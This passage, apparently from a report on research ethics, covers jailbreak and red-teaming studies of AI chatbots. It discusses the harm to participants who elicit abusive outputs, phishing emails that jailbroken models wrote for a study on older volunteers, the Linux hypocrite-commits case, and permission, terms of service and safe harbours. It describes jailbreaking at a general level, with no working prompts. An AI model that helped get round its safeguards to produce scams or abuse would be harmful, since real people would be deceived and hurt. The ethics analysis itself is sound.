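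The debriefing would therefore matter a great deal. Telling people that a reply was fake may not be enough, since they have just learned that the researchers lied to them. Oregon State recommends a demonstration when an explanation alone might not convince people. Here the researchers could show participants the prepared text and the rule that triggered it. *On the (Mis)Use of Deception in Web-Based Research* warns that full debriefing and data withdrawal are particularly hard in web studies, where a participant can close the browser at any time. Someone who quits right after the fake reply would go on believing it. A laboratory session is safer, and an online study should at least have a way to contact people who leave early.

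A better option is to tell participants beforehand that some replies may be simulated, without saying which. Participants then agree to the deception in advance, and anyone who quits early knows that what they saw may not be real. However, participants may try less hard or take the replies less seriously, which is a real drawback in a study of how people react to success. Most other questions could be studied using a harmless secret, without deception.

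### AI-written scams and older volunteers

In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), Fred Heiding and colleagues used jailbreaking to get AI models to write phishing emails, then tested the emails on 108 older volunteers. The emails fooled about 11% of them. The researchers carried out the attacks themselves, so the volunteers were targets, as the Indiana students had been, except that they had volunteered for the study.

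How much consent improves the ethics of a phishing study depends on what the volunteers agree to. Volunteers who accept that they may receive fake scams at unannounced times have given real consent, even though each message will still try to fool them. If they signed up only for a study of email habits and then receive a scam, they have agreed to very little of what matters. A board reviewing such a study should therefore read the invitation at least as carefully as the phishing emails.

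Fuller consent needn't ruin the results. Volunteers who expect a scam at some point are probably more alert than other people their age, so the study is likely to underestimate how often people that age fall for scams. An underestimate is enough if the aim is to show that AI-written scams can fool older people, as kc argued about phishing research in general.

A study in which AI-written scams succeeded 11% of the time does not show that AI makes scams more effective. Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz measured the same rate in 2006 with messages they had designed themselves. The match is probably a coincidence, since the two studies had different participants and messages, but it shows that a single percentage is weak evidence of AI's contribution. To measure that contribution, researchers would have to send some volunteers scams written by people. The extra deception would be easier to justify than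 a study that leaves the question open.

Choosing older people is fair if the research is about protecting them, and age alone doesn't make someone unable to consent. But some older people have memory problems and may forget that they agreed to take part. They may then mistake the simulated scam for a real one, or not understand the debriefing. Researchers can reduce this risk by checking that volunteers understand the study when they join and by reminding them occasionally that it is still running. They should also read every AI-written message before sending it, since a model told to be persuasive might generate a threat that someone will lose their pension.

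A student who clicks on a fake link may feel foolish briefly, but an older person may worry that it's a sign of decline, or that their children will want to take over their finances. Researchers should debrief older volunteers privately and soon, preferably in a conversation, and shouldn't tell relatives or carers who clicked.

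## Harm from exposure to harmful outputs

Participants in a jailbreak study can give free and fully informed consent and still be harmed, because the text they try to obtain is often unpleasant. Researchers usually call the result "distress", a word that covers several different harms. A precaution against one may not prevent another.

*Passing distress* means feeling upset, tense or disgusted for a few minutes or hours. It is the easiest harm to measure, because researchers can ask people how they feel before and after a session.

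*Lasting trauma* involves symptoms such as nightmares, avoidance and *intrusions*, which are unwanted memories that keep coming back. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes a case of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) in an online content moderator. Gillespie and colleagues point out that the diagnostic criteria for PTSD include repeated exposure to traumatic content at work.

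People can also come to think worse of a group they belong to. Psychologists measure *collective self-esteem*, which is how highly people value their own group and think others value it, and *stigma consciousness*, which is how much they expect to be stereotyped. A participant could leave a session in a decent mood but more convinced that others look down on people like them, which a mood questionnaire would not detect.

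*Moral injury* is the guilt and shame people can feel after doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates their deepest moral beliefs. The concept comes from research on war veterans. A participant in a jailbreak study could suffer it without reading anything upsetting. For example, instructions for making a weapon are dull, but someone who has talked a chatbot into providing them may feel guilty. An ethics review board that only checks for offensive content would overlook this risk.

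### Why asking may be worse than reading

Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* that red-teaming carries risks that reading the same material does not. A red-teamer acts as a malicious user, works out what harm that user might do, gets the model to help, records the result and starts again. They call this *interactional labor*. Unlike a content moderator, who judges material that other people made, a red-teamer helps to make it.

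Pendse and colleagues argue by analogy because they have no new data on red-teamers. American veterans who had killed someone in war had more symptoms of PTSD than those who hadn't, even after researchers accounted for exposure to violence. Some actors who played patients with depression or cancer for medical trainees began to have similar symptoms. In a virtual-reality version of Milgram's obedience experiment, people showed signs of stress when they gave electric shocks to a learner they knew wasn't real. These signs were weaker but still present when the learner communicated only by text.

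The comparison with veterans is weak, since killing a person is very different from typing an insult. The text-only learner is much closer to a chatbot, and that experiment suggests that knowing nobody is being hurt doesn't remove all the stress. But the experiment still had an apparent victim, whereas a chatbot's racist joke has no victim present unless the participant belongs to the group it targets.

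In *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) surveyed 67 people who moderate content, label data or red-team AI systems, and interviewed 22. They found that the better people were at getting a model to produce harmful output, the worse they could feel about themselves. One red-teamer who worked from a prepared list of prompts was reassured not to have written them, which is consistent with part of the harm coming from authorship. However, only nine of the people surveyed and seven of those interviewed did any red-teaming. Several of them also moderated content, so it's hard to know which job caused the harm.

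There is also a good argument that reading transcripts is worse than attacking, because an attacker chooses the topic, has some idea of what's coming and can change direction, while a reader gets whatever is next in the pile. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports that when Anthropic had crowdworkers attack its models and others review the transcripts, its researchers treated reviewing as the potentially riskier job. Each job may be worse in a different way, since attackers have more to feel guilty about and readers have less control over what they see.

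### Attacking stereotypes about one's own university

The most detailed study of what red-teaming does to ordinary participants is *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, by Sieun Kim and colleagues at KAIST and Keimyung University in South Korea. They asked 20 people to get chatbots to express stereotypes about *jibangdae*, a derogatory term for universities outside the Seoul area. Many Koreans assume that people who went to these universities are less able, which affects their chances in hiring and even dating.

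The team advertised on two online forums, with a warning that the study might involve offensive content about applicants' education. It asked the 117 applicants to describe times when the stereotype had upset them, to check that they had relevant experience. Applicants also completed a questionnaire on PTSD symptoms. The team excluded the seven who reported any sign of *hyperarousal*, such as disturbed sleep or being constantly on guard, and told them where to find counselling. It then selected 20 participants and paid each of them $38 for a video call of two to two and a half hours.

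Each session began with 20 minutes of teaching about AI bias and red-teaming. Participants then had 45 minutes to attack a chatbot of their choice, usually ChatGPT, and filled in questionnaires immediately before and after. Researchers trained in counselling psychology watched for signs of distress. Afterwards, participants had a five-minute guided meditation, an interview and a debriefing. They could stop at any time and still receive full pay, and one stopped the task ten minutes early.

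Together they made 82 attempts and judged 52 of them successful.

| Measure | Change after the task | Effect size (*d*) | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress, from 0 to 100 | Rose | 1.08 | < 0.001 |
| Negative mood | Rose | 1.00 | < 0.001 |
| Stigma consciousness | Rose | 0.71 | 0.005 |
| Collective self-esteem | Fell | 0.47 | 0.049 |
| Individual self-esteem | No significant change | 0.27 | 0.241 |
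| Positive mood | No significant change | 0.08 | 0.708 |

Here *d* is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes, which measures how much they varied between people. (The last two values follow from Kim and colleagues' test statistics.) Researchers usually call anything above 0.8 a large effect, but a large *d* of this kind shows that a change was consistent, not that it was severe. If the changes in distress followed a bell curve, a *d* of 1.08 would mean about six people in seven became more distressed, but they might all have gone only from 10 to about 20 on the 100-point scale.

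The increases in distress and negative mood are convincing. The fall in collective self-esteem is less certain, because the team ran ten such comparisons and one could easily reach *p* = 0.049 by chance. However, the rise in stigma consciousness is consistent with that fall, and two parts of the collective self-esteem scale also fell significantly: how participants thought others valued their group (*d* = 0.49) and how worthy they felt as members of it (*d* = 0.61).

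Kim and colleagues describe individual self-esteem as stable and suggest that people may have protected it by seeing their pain as a contribution to others. That's possible, but average self-esteem fell slightly, and a study of 20 people would fail to detect a real decline of that size about four times in five. The result rules out a collapse in self-esteem but not a modest drop.

Five participants' reactions worried the researchers enough that they recommended follow-up support. One had a pounding heart and had begun to accept what the chatbot wrote instead of disputing it. Two felt hurt and tense, as if their own futures might not turn out well. Two others felt drained and ashamed. For two of the five, being a *jibangdae* student temporarily seemed to matter more than anything about them as individuals.

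Some of this distress came from the chatbot's apparent authority. One participant felt as if "the whole world is speaking to me", since the model had learned from what people in general write. Although these participants had spent 45 minutes trying to elicit insults, they were inclined to take them as what people in general think, which made them harder to dismiss than a stranger's opinion.

Asking for discriminatory text also seems to have hurt people. One participant failed at every attack, and so never obtained the text, but still felt ashamed of trying to get ChatGPT to agree that *jibangdae* students were inferior. Another felt guilty about using other people's experiences of discrimination as material. Several found refusals comforting, even though refusals meant failing the task. These accounts support Pendse and colleagues' view better than the comparison with veterans does, though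 they come from only a few people.

Most participants nevertheless spoke well of the experience and were willing to do it again. Fourteen of the 20 said 45 minutes was too short. Many felt what Kim and colleagues call empowerment. They were proud of their successes, thought their experience of discrimination had become a kind of expertise, and believed they were helping to protect other people from biased AI.

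The evidence for empowerment is weaker than the evidence for distress. It comes from interviews conducted by the same researchers who had just taught participants that red-teaming makes AI safer, and people have a reason to decide that an unpleasant hour was worthwhile. The team also measured positive mood, which didn't rise. But people can find something both upsetting and valuable, and a researcher who dismissed what participants said about its value would underestimate their ability to judge their own experience.

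### What the experiment leaves open

The study had no control group, so it can't show which part of the session caused the distress. Participants recalled past discrimination, worked hard at an unfamiliar task, typed things they didn't believe and read insults about themselves. Answering questions twice in an hour about how Seoul graduates see them might also raise stigma consciousness a little.

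Researchers could pair each attacker with another *jibangdae* student who only reads the attacker's transcript, which would separate the effect of asking for harmful outputs from the effect of reading them. They could also have some participants attack stereotypes about a group they don't belong to, which would show how much worse exposure is when the insults are about oneself. Both designs expose more people to the material, but boards now decide on such studies with almost no evidence.

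Kim and colleagues also took no measurements after the day of the session. They gave the second set of questionnaires straight after the task, before the meditation and debriefing, when distress was probably near its peak. The figures therefore can't show whether people felt better an hour later or still felt bad the next month. Participants had free access to counselling for a week, and none reported sustained distress.

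The study probably understates the harm to expect in some settings and overstates it in others. The team screened out the applicants it considered most at risk and supervised the rest one at a time, so the same task might do more harm on a crowdwork platform. But the team also looked for people whom the stereotype had already upset, and most jailbreak studies don't ask participants to collect insults about themselves.

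### Why moderators are a poor guide

Most research on the harm from vile content concerns professional content moderators. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) surveyed 160 moderators at an international company, about 80% of the company's moderators. Of the 160, 24.4% had moderate to severe psychological distress. An earlier survey found a rate of 34.6%, but it recruited anonymously online, and moderators harmed by the job may have been more willing to respond.

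Moderators who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. Spence and DeMarco call this a dose–response effect, meaning more exposure goes with more harm. But people who saw such content weekly or monthly were hardly any worse off than people who saw it even less often. The main difference was between daily exposure and anything less, which is mildly encouraging for anyone planning a single session.

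Applying these rates to research participants is misleading because their exposure is much lower. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, 61% of content workers spent 30 to 40 hours a week on such material. The red-teamers spent a median of 15 hours each week, 20 times the length of the Korean task. Moderators see images and video as well as text, and more than a third of those in Spence and DeMarco's survey had encountered child sexual abuse material.

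Even a short session can cause passing distress. *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated moderation task in which members of the public judge a few dozen images, most of them disturbing. The task consistently increases negative mood and anxiety. The evidence of lasting trauma, however, comes mostly from people with far more exposure.

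Some participants also see far more harmful output than others in the same study. Around 50 of Anthropic's 324 crowdworkers produced about 80% of its 38,961 attacks, an average of more than 600 each. That would take about 60 hours at ten conversations an hour, the minimum pace Ganguli and colleagues observed. An average across all 324 workers would not show this, so a board should ask about the maximum time any participant may spend on the task.

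Automation may reduce the number of people exposed but make the remaining work more distressing. *Locating Risk* (2025) notes that as software takes over routine annotation, people increasingly get the sensitive tasks, such as labelling accounts of trauma or simulating harmful behaviour. Pendse and colleagues expect a similar shift in red-teaming, where people may have to look for the disturbing material that automated attackers rarely produce.

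### How Anthropic protected its crowdworkers

Ganguli and colleagues ran their project between November 2021 and June 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, when little guidance existed on protecting people who attack chatbots. They interviewed professionals who had managed workers exposed to harmful content and based several protections on the professionals' advice.

Attackers got a clear warning about what they might see. No topic was compulsory, and the instructions urged them to stay within their own tolerance for risk. The team also recommended taking breaks, limiting time on the task and alternating it with milder work.

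Other protections applied only to the smaller group who reviewed the transcripts. Reviewers could preview a transcript and skip it, and they earned at least $20 an hour. They also shared a chat channel with the researchers, who sent them a survey about their mood. Most attackers received $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, so their hourly pay fell if they took their time. The interface also showed attackers two replies at every turn and asked which was more harmful. This gave the researchers twice as many chances to find a failure, but meant attackers had up to twice as much harmful text to read.

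The surveyed reviewers reported little distress, with averages of 0.31 for feeling upset and 0.24 for feeling ashamed on a scale from 0 to 4. These averages come from 49 responses by 15 reviewers. Ganguli and colleagues write that the attackers enjoyed their task too, based on surveys and informal feedback, but the published ratings don't cover the attackers. The survey presumably also missed people who had quit because they hated the work.

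This was a careful effort for its time, and the published account is detailed enough for others to criticise and improve on. But the ethics review was informal and internal, so nobody outside the company had to agree that the protections were enough.

### Which protections work

Few of the usual protections have good evidence behind them, and almost none of it comes from people attacking chatbots.

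**Screening** is sensible but unproven. A quarter of the people who passed the Korean team's screening still had worrying reactions, so a questionnaire about past trauma doesn't predict every bad reaction. Without unscreened participants to compare them with, nobody can tell how much harm the screening prevented. In one exploratory result, participants who were more satisfied with their own university tended to have smaller increases in distress. How people feel about the group they will be discussing might therefore be a simpler screening question, although a correlation among 20 people could easily disappear in a larger sample.

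Warnings probably don't make harmful content less upsetting. *The use of trigger warnings on social media* cites six experiments by Sanson and colleagues in which warnings made no meaningful difference to students' negative feelings, intrusive thoughts or avoidance. Researchers should still give warnings, because people need them to decide whether to take part. But a warning only reduces harm if someone acts on it by declining or skipping something, so researchers can't count it as protection if their study offers no way to skip.

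**Filters and previews** have mixed results. Lewitzka and colleagues review an experiment in which people who could adjust the blur on disturbing images were in a better mood afterwards than people who saw them unblurred, while a fixed blur made no clear difference. In another study, professional moderators reported more positive feelings after two weeks of greyscale images and fewer after two weeks of blurred ones, and neither filter changed their negative feelings. This suggests that control over the filter matters more than the filter itself. The closest equivalent for text would be hiding a reply until the participant chooses to open it, but nobody seems to have tested this with jailbreak participants.

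Letting people choose their own topics also gives them control, as long as nobody undermines that choice. In *Organization Matters* (2025), a professional red-teamer describes managers gradually replacing men with women on a team that tested for AI pornography, until only women did the work. Researchers can avoid a milder version of this by not asking participants to switch to a topic that the dataset lacks.

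Time limits have better support than breaks, because moderators with daily exposure are worse off than other moderators. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, poorer sleep was associated with more weekly hours of exposure and with longer unbroken stretches of it. Neither finding proves that exposure was the cause. Researchers shouldn't rely on participants to stop themselves, since many of the Korean participants wanted more time. Kim and colleagues offered a break but didn't measure distress again after it.

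**Monitoring** in the Korean study at least identified people who might need help, but it is expensive because someone with training has to watch each participant. A study of 500 crowdworkers could instead ask for a quick distress rating after each chat and end the session if the rating passes a set level. The researchers should explain this beforehand and pay in full even if a session ends early, or participants will learn to hide their distress. Gillespie and colleagues warn that monitoring wellbeing in a workplace can turn into surveillance.

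The evidence that counselling helps is weak. Content moderators who used their company's wellbeing service had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma (trauma from exposure to other people's suffering) than those who didn't, but the two groups did not differ significantly in distress. An earlier survey found no benefit on either measure. These comparisons may understate the benefit of counselling, because people often seek help when they feel bad. Moderators who worried about confidentiality were considerably more distressed, so an independent counsellor is a better choice than one who reports to the research team.

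Low use of a support service is weak evidence that participants were unharmed. The organisers of the 2023 DEF CON event reportedly took the absence of visits to the on-call therapists as a sign that the event had been safe. Gillespie and colleagues reply that people may avoid help because of stigma or because they don't realise they need it. The same caution applies to the Korean study, which relied on participants to report any continuing distress.

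Pendse and colleagues suggest borrowing *de-roling* from the theatre, where actors use small rituals to separate themselves from a character. A jailbreak participant could attack from an account under an invented name, log out at the end and then talk about how it felt. They also recommend peer support, citing a survey in which moderators who talked to colleagues were less distressed. Kim and colleagues propose that researchers also count a chatbot's good replies as achievements, so that participants can succeed without being insulted. None of these ideas has been properly tested on red-teamers, but they require few resources and seem unlikely to do harm.

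**Follow-up** is the only way to find out whether harm lasts, though it doesn't prevent harm. It is clearly feasible, since *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* tracked moderators in a support programme for 18 months. For a jailbreak study, a short questionnaire after a week and another after a month could be enough. Crowdwork platforms let researchers contact past participants without knowing their names, so anonymity is not a good reason to skip follow-up.

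### Whether 45 minutes of distress is minimal risk

KAIST's review board approved the Korean study. An American board would also have to decide whether the risk was minimal, meaning no greater than in daily life or routine examinations, and it could reasonably conclude either way.

The case for calling the risk minimal is that daily life is often upsetting. People get rejected for jobs, argue with relatives and watch distressing films, and a questionnaire would probably detect many of those experiences too. Routine psychological examinations also ask about painful memories. The participants could stop whenever they liked, but only one did. Most wanted to continue, and nobody reported lasting distress.

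The opposing argument is that few ordinary 45-minute activities leave a quarter of carefully selected adults in a state where a psychologist recommends support. The participants also became more conscious of stigma, which could affect how they approach a job interview long after their mood has recovered. The baseline should be the general population's daily life rather than the participants' own, so the fact that they already face this prejudice doesn't answer the objection.

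The absence of reported lasting distress in the Korean results is also weak evidence of safety. If the true rate of lasting distress were 14%, a study of 20 people would still have about a 5% chance of finding no cases. The results are therefore compatible with lasting distress in one participant in ten, which would exceed minimal risk.

The case against treating a study as minimal risk is stronger when participants elicit abuse about themselves, at least until somebody measures how long the effects last. It is much weaker for studies that involve eliciting fake news or a harmless secret, since there is little reason to expect comparable distress. Classifying the abuse studies as more than minimal risk would send them to the full board, which could require a time limit and follow-up. If researchers then followed 300 participants in such studies for a month and found no lasting distress, the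 true rate of lasting distress would very likely be below 1%, and boards would have a good reason to relax those requirements.

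## Permission to attack a system

Consent forms and ethics boards protect the people who take part in a jailbreak study, but the system those people attack usually belongs to a company. Professionals in *offensive security*, who test computer systems by attacking them, get the owner's permission before they start, and their field defines a red team as an authorised group. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) uses the term more loosely, for outsiders who may or may not have the company's consent.

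*Authorisation* in offensive security has four parts:

- The owner of the system agrees to the attack.
- A written *scope* lists the systems that testers may attack, and everything else is off limits.
- *Rules of engagement* set out which methods the testers may use and what they must do with any private data they find.
- The testers have a duty to stop once they have proved a flaw, caused damage or strayed outside the scope.

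An owner can authorise testers through a public statement instead of negotiating with each one. HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties (programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws), advises its clients to publish one authorising good-faith research, though each client still decides which systems are in scope. On the duty to stop, Anthropic's disclosure policy expects researchers to do only what is "minimally required" to prove that a flaw exists, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

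In a jailbreak study, the scope might be one version of one chatbot and a short list of topics. A professional would probably notice when they left that scope, but an ordinary participant may not, so researchers should build the limits into the software instead of relying on a page of instructions.

### Permission, consent and board approval

Authorisation is different from a participant's consent and from an IRB's approval, and a study can have any one of the three without the others. An employer that secretly sends its staff fake phishing emails has authorisation because it owns the network, but it usually has neither the staff's consent nor an IRB's approval. If a hobbyist gets friends to jailbreak a chatbot without asking its maker or an IRB, the hobbyist has only the friends' consent. And if an IRB waives consent for an experiment that sends fake messages to users of a dating site, and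 the researchers don't ask the site, the experiment has only the IRB's approval.

Studies often have two of the three: consent from participants, ethics review, and permission from the system's owner. The fake-news experiment had consent and IRB approval, but its ethics statement does not mention permission from OpenAI. Anthropic's crowdworkers had agreed to the work and had the company's permission, but the only ethics review was informal and internal.

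None of the three permissions can replace another, because each comes from someone with different authority. Participants can accept a risk to themselves, but they can't waive a company's right to control its servers. A company that wants its chatbot tested can't consent on a student's behalf to an hour of reading abuse.

### Flawed patches for Linux

The best-known case of research without permission involved Linux rather than AI. Linux is a free operating system that runs much of the world's infrastructure. Anyone can propose a change to its core, the *kernel*, by emailing a *patch*, and developers called *maintainers* decide whether to accept it.

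In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether Linux kernel maintainers would notice patches that fixed a small problem but introduced a security flaw. They called these patches "hypocrite commits" (a *commit* is a recorded change to the code) and sent them under false names. Kroah-Hartman, one of the leading maintainers, writes in the slides *Trust and the Linux kernel* (2025) that they did this without consent, notice or ethics review.

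According to IEEE S&P (2021), a statement from the security conference that had accepted the paper, the researchers sent five patches. Three were flawed, and the maintainers accepted none of them. The researchers meant the fourth to be flawed too, but they misunderstood the code and wrote a valid fix, which the maintainers accepted. The fifth was unrelated to the study and went out from one of the fake addresses by accident. It listed "James Bond" as its author, and the maintainers ignored it.

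Kroah-Hartman takes the three rejections as evidence that Linux's review process works, though he adds that "we got lucky". The conference's programme committee noted that the maintainers may have rejected the patches for reasons unrelated to the hidden flaws. It concluded that the experiments did not convincingly support the paper's main claims.

The reviewers had rated the paper in the top 5% of submissions. One briefly mentioned a possible ethical concern, but nobody followed up on it. After the authors posted the abstract on Twitter in November 2020, other researchers objected, and the conference asked the authors to consult their IRB. The board ruled that the study was outside its jurisdiction because it was not human-subjects research, and the conference kept the paper. The conference committee later found that the authors had given the board too little detail about the experiment,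 and admitted that it had been a mistake to ask for a ruling after the fact.

The IRB's ruling that the study was not human-subjects research is debatable even with full information. Wu and Lu emailed maintainers and studied their responses, which looks like research on human subjects, but the pair could argue that they were studying a review process, not individuals. The programme committee couldn't agree on this question either. Michael Oakes, a senior research official at Minnesota, defended the ruling in Times Higher Education's *Minnesota seeks rethink on computing ethics after Linux sting* (2021), but agreed that the researchers should have asked for permission. His views are compatible because a study can fall outside an IRB's remit and still need the consent of whoever runs the system.

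The dispute grew much larger in April 2021, when the same group sent more poor-quality patches. Kroah-Hartman suspected another experiment, told the group to stop and called for maintainers to reject everything from the university. The researchers replied, correctly, that these patches were genuine and belonged to a different project. By then nobody could tell deliberately bad patches from careless ones, so the maintainers reviewed 435 earlier commits from the university again. They found 349 correct, 25 that later commits had already fixed and 39 that still needed fixing. Kroah-Hartman credits 95 developers with the review, while a reader commenting on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) counted 85.

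The Linux Foundation, which supports the kernel's development, asked the university to identify every deliberately flawed patch, withdraw the paper, and make sure future experiments on people had prior review and, normally, consent. The researchers apologised on April 24 and withdrew the paper two days later, before the programme committee could vote on retracting it.

The University of Minnesota's *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021) explained that the researchers hadn't asked for permission because the maintainers would then have been "on the lookout" for bad patches. Phishing researchers make the same argument, which is weak in both cases because researchers have other options. The Minnesota researchers could have asked the project's leaders without alerting individual maintainers, and the leaders could have arranged for somebody to stop any flawed patch that got through. Or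 they could have recruited developers to review code for a simulated project. The programme committee thought a controlled experiment of this kind would have produced equal or better evidence with much less potential for harm.

Asking only the leaders would have secured authorisation, but not the consent of the individual developers. The Linux kernel community's *Researcher Guidelines* now require researchers to fully inform the developers involved and get their explicit agreement. According to the guidelines, maintainers have agreed to receive patches sent in good faith, but not deliberately flawed ones.

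Some LWN readers thought the outrage was excessive. One pointed out that his employer regularly sends fake phishing emails, which is annoying but hardly comparable to secret drug trials. Another replied that someone senior would have approved those tests. This is a good answer because an employer has some authority over its network and its employees' working time, while the Minnesota team had no authority over either.

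Wu and Lu were emailing people, though they seem to have thought of their target as a process. One maintainer spotted an error, suggested ways to fix it and never got a reply. If a flawed patch had got into Linux, its users would have been at risk without ever hearing of the study.

An attack on a chatbot can also affect the people who deal with reports of misuse. Staff may read conversations that an automated filter has flagged, and OpenAI reports apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house. If a participant's experiment looks like a real crime, someone may investigate it for hours when they could have been helping a real victim. Asking the company for permission also gives it a chance to warn these people.

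The conference responded by setting up an ethics committee that can reject a paper even if an IRB has approved it, and the university promised ethics training for its researchers. According to Kroah-Hartman, incorrect patches began arriving from the university again in December 2021, and the university admitted in February 2022 that the training had never happened. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2026) names the case among the controversies behind the growing interest in ethics at security conferences.

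### Attacking a copy or the live product

Researchers can often avoid such problems by attacking a copy of a model. Some developers let anyone download a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and run the model on their own computers. Walter's harassment experiments used a model of this kind. Attacking a copy can't disturb other customers, alarm the developer's staff or cause anyone to lose an account. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers favour Meta's Llama models partly for this reason.

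Researchers who run their own copy of a model are still bound by the developer's licence. Under Llama 2's, for instance, people lost access if they used the model's outputs in intellectual property litigation. Generating some material, particularly images and video, is also illegal in certain places whatever the purpose. A copy lacks the filters that a company puts around its live product, so researchers can't use it to test how well the whole product resists attack. This matters little in a study of how novices behave, because the researchers can add their own filters.

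Some questions require the live product, and companies sometimes give permission to attack it. AI developers helped run the Gray Swan contest, for example. OpenAI also has a network of outside red-teamers. It selects them through applications and assigns them to projects, some for as little as five to ten hours a year. For other work, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) allow case-by-case exceptions that may require written terms and cover only the approved partner, use and conditions. Such exceptions are close to what a security professional would call authorisation.

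The drawback is that the company chooses who gets to study it. Longpre and colleagues say researchers have a strong impression that knowing people at OpenAI helps, and they add that applicants without connections may hear nothing. A researcher who gets permission should have the company confirm in writing which accounts it won't suspend, who can halt the study, and that it can't veto the results.

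Attacking a live product without permission now clearly breaks OpenAI's rules. The policies in force since November 20, 2026 prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". They also allow "model evaluation and benchmarking", so a researcher could argue that a jailbreak study counts as evaluation, but the specific prohibitions make this a weak argument. Repeating the fake-news experiment on ChatGPT today without OpenAI's agreement would mean asking every participant to break these rules.

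*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025. All five prohibited "platform abuse", which often included breaching a model's guardrails or getting round a ban, but the details varied a lot. The companies also update their terms at irregular intervals, so a study that complied when an ethics board approved it may not comply when it begins. OpenAI's minimum age was 13, but most of the others set 18, so a study with teenagers could break the terms because of the participants' ages alone.

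Breaking a company's terms isn't always unethical. In ordinary security testing, owners can refuse permission partly because the testing might break their systems. But a chatbot's flaws also affect the public, and a company's wish to avoid embarrassment is a poor reason to leave them undiscovered. An expert may well be justified in carefully trying a few attacks from their own account after the company has ignored a request for permission.

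It's much harder to justify recruiting 90 amateurs to do the same. They take on risks to help answer a question that probably isn't theirs, and they make far more attempts than it takes to prove a flaw. Researchers studying their behaviour can almost always use a copy of the system. If no suitable copy exists and the company refuses permission, the researchers should usually change their research question.

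### Who gets banned or sued

Participants who use their own accounts have accepted the company's terms themselves, so the company will act against them rather than the research team. Neither IRB approval nor a signed consent form binds the company.

Participants risk having their accounts suspended. Longpre and colleagues know of suspensions at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during research in the public interest. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied other people's work. Suspensions without refunds can quickly cost hundreds of dollars, so a participant who earns a $15 gift card could easily end up worse off. Blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses also make it hard to open a new account.

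Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025. The figure covers every kind of violation and doesn't show how many of those users were doing research, but a company that bans accounts at that rate is unlikely to notice one participant's good intentions. OpenAI lets users appeal, and researchers could at least give participants a letter to support an appeal.

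Lawsuits are less likely but could be much more serious. In the United States, a company can sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act over unauthorised access to a computer, or under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act over getting around technical protections on copyrighted work. How these laws apply to attacks on AI models is complicated. Most of the legal threats that Longpre and colleagues cite come from older security research. In one case involving AI, OpenAI accused the New York Times of hacking because of how the newspaper had tested OpenAI's models before suing over copyright.

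Some violations of each law are also crimes. The Justice Department announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that this policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. An experiment that tries to get a chatbot to tell racist jokes may not count as security research.

A company has little to gain by suing someone who typed rude prompts for an hour. Still, the researchers and the university should carry the legal risk, because the researchers designed the task and the university has lawyers and insurance. Participants are the least able to bear that risk, and warning them about it in a consent form doesn't remove it. Supplying the accounts shifts most of the risk to the researchers and the university. The university should also promise in writing to cover a participant's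 costs if a company takes action over anything the instructions asked for.

### Safe harbours

A *safe harbour* is a promise to protect people who meet certain conditions. Longpre and colleagues propose two for AI research. Under the *legal* safe harbour, companies would promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows their disclosure policies, which typically include rules on privacy and on when to publish a flaw. Under the *technical* one, companies would promise not to suspend the researchers' accounts.

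How much the legal promise protects researchers depends on who decides what counts as good faith. When Longpre and colleagues wrote their paper, Meta and Anthropic kept that decision entirely for themselves, which made their promises to security researchers much less reassuring. The proposal would instead have researchers justify their conduct afterwards, in court if necessary.

The proposal offers two ways for a company to carry out the technical promise. The company could let trusted outside bodies, such as universities, decide who gets protected access, and each body would be responsible for any misuse through its own access keys. Alternatively, it could run a transparent appeals process, with reasons given for decisions and, ideally, independent reviewers.

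OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft of the proposal, though its current usage policies contain no general exemption for academics. HackerOne (2026) launched a safe harbour for AI research in January. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over authorised research and to support researchers if others do. They also can't withdraw the protection retroactively or decide alone what counts as good faith. But adoption is voluntary and doesn't change a programme's scope, so a company could adopt the safe harbour and still exclude its main chatbot.

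One objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on how people behaved, not on what they called themselves, so malicious users would gain nothing. Judging behavior works well for lawsuits, which come after the fact, but less well for account suspensions, because someone who has already extracted instructions for a weapon no longer needs the account. For dangerous topics, outside review in advance is much safer than an appeal afterwards.

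Longpre and colleagues also acknowledge that companies might accept only a few partners or exclude their critics. They note that no company can promise immunity from prosecution, so protection against criminal charges would have to come from governments.

These proposals were also written with researchers in mind, and a novice working for a gift card may not count as one. Access through a university's keys suits ordinary participants best, because the university would decide who takes part and be responsible for what they do, which would give it a strong reason to supervise them. The protection should end with the session, since a participant who tries the same jailbreak at home the next day isn't doing research.

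### Agents that reach real websites

An AI agent can affect systems that belong to neither the researchers nor the agent's developer. If a participant tricks a shopping agent into attacking an online shop, the developer may have authorised the test, but the shop hasn't.

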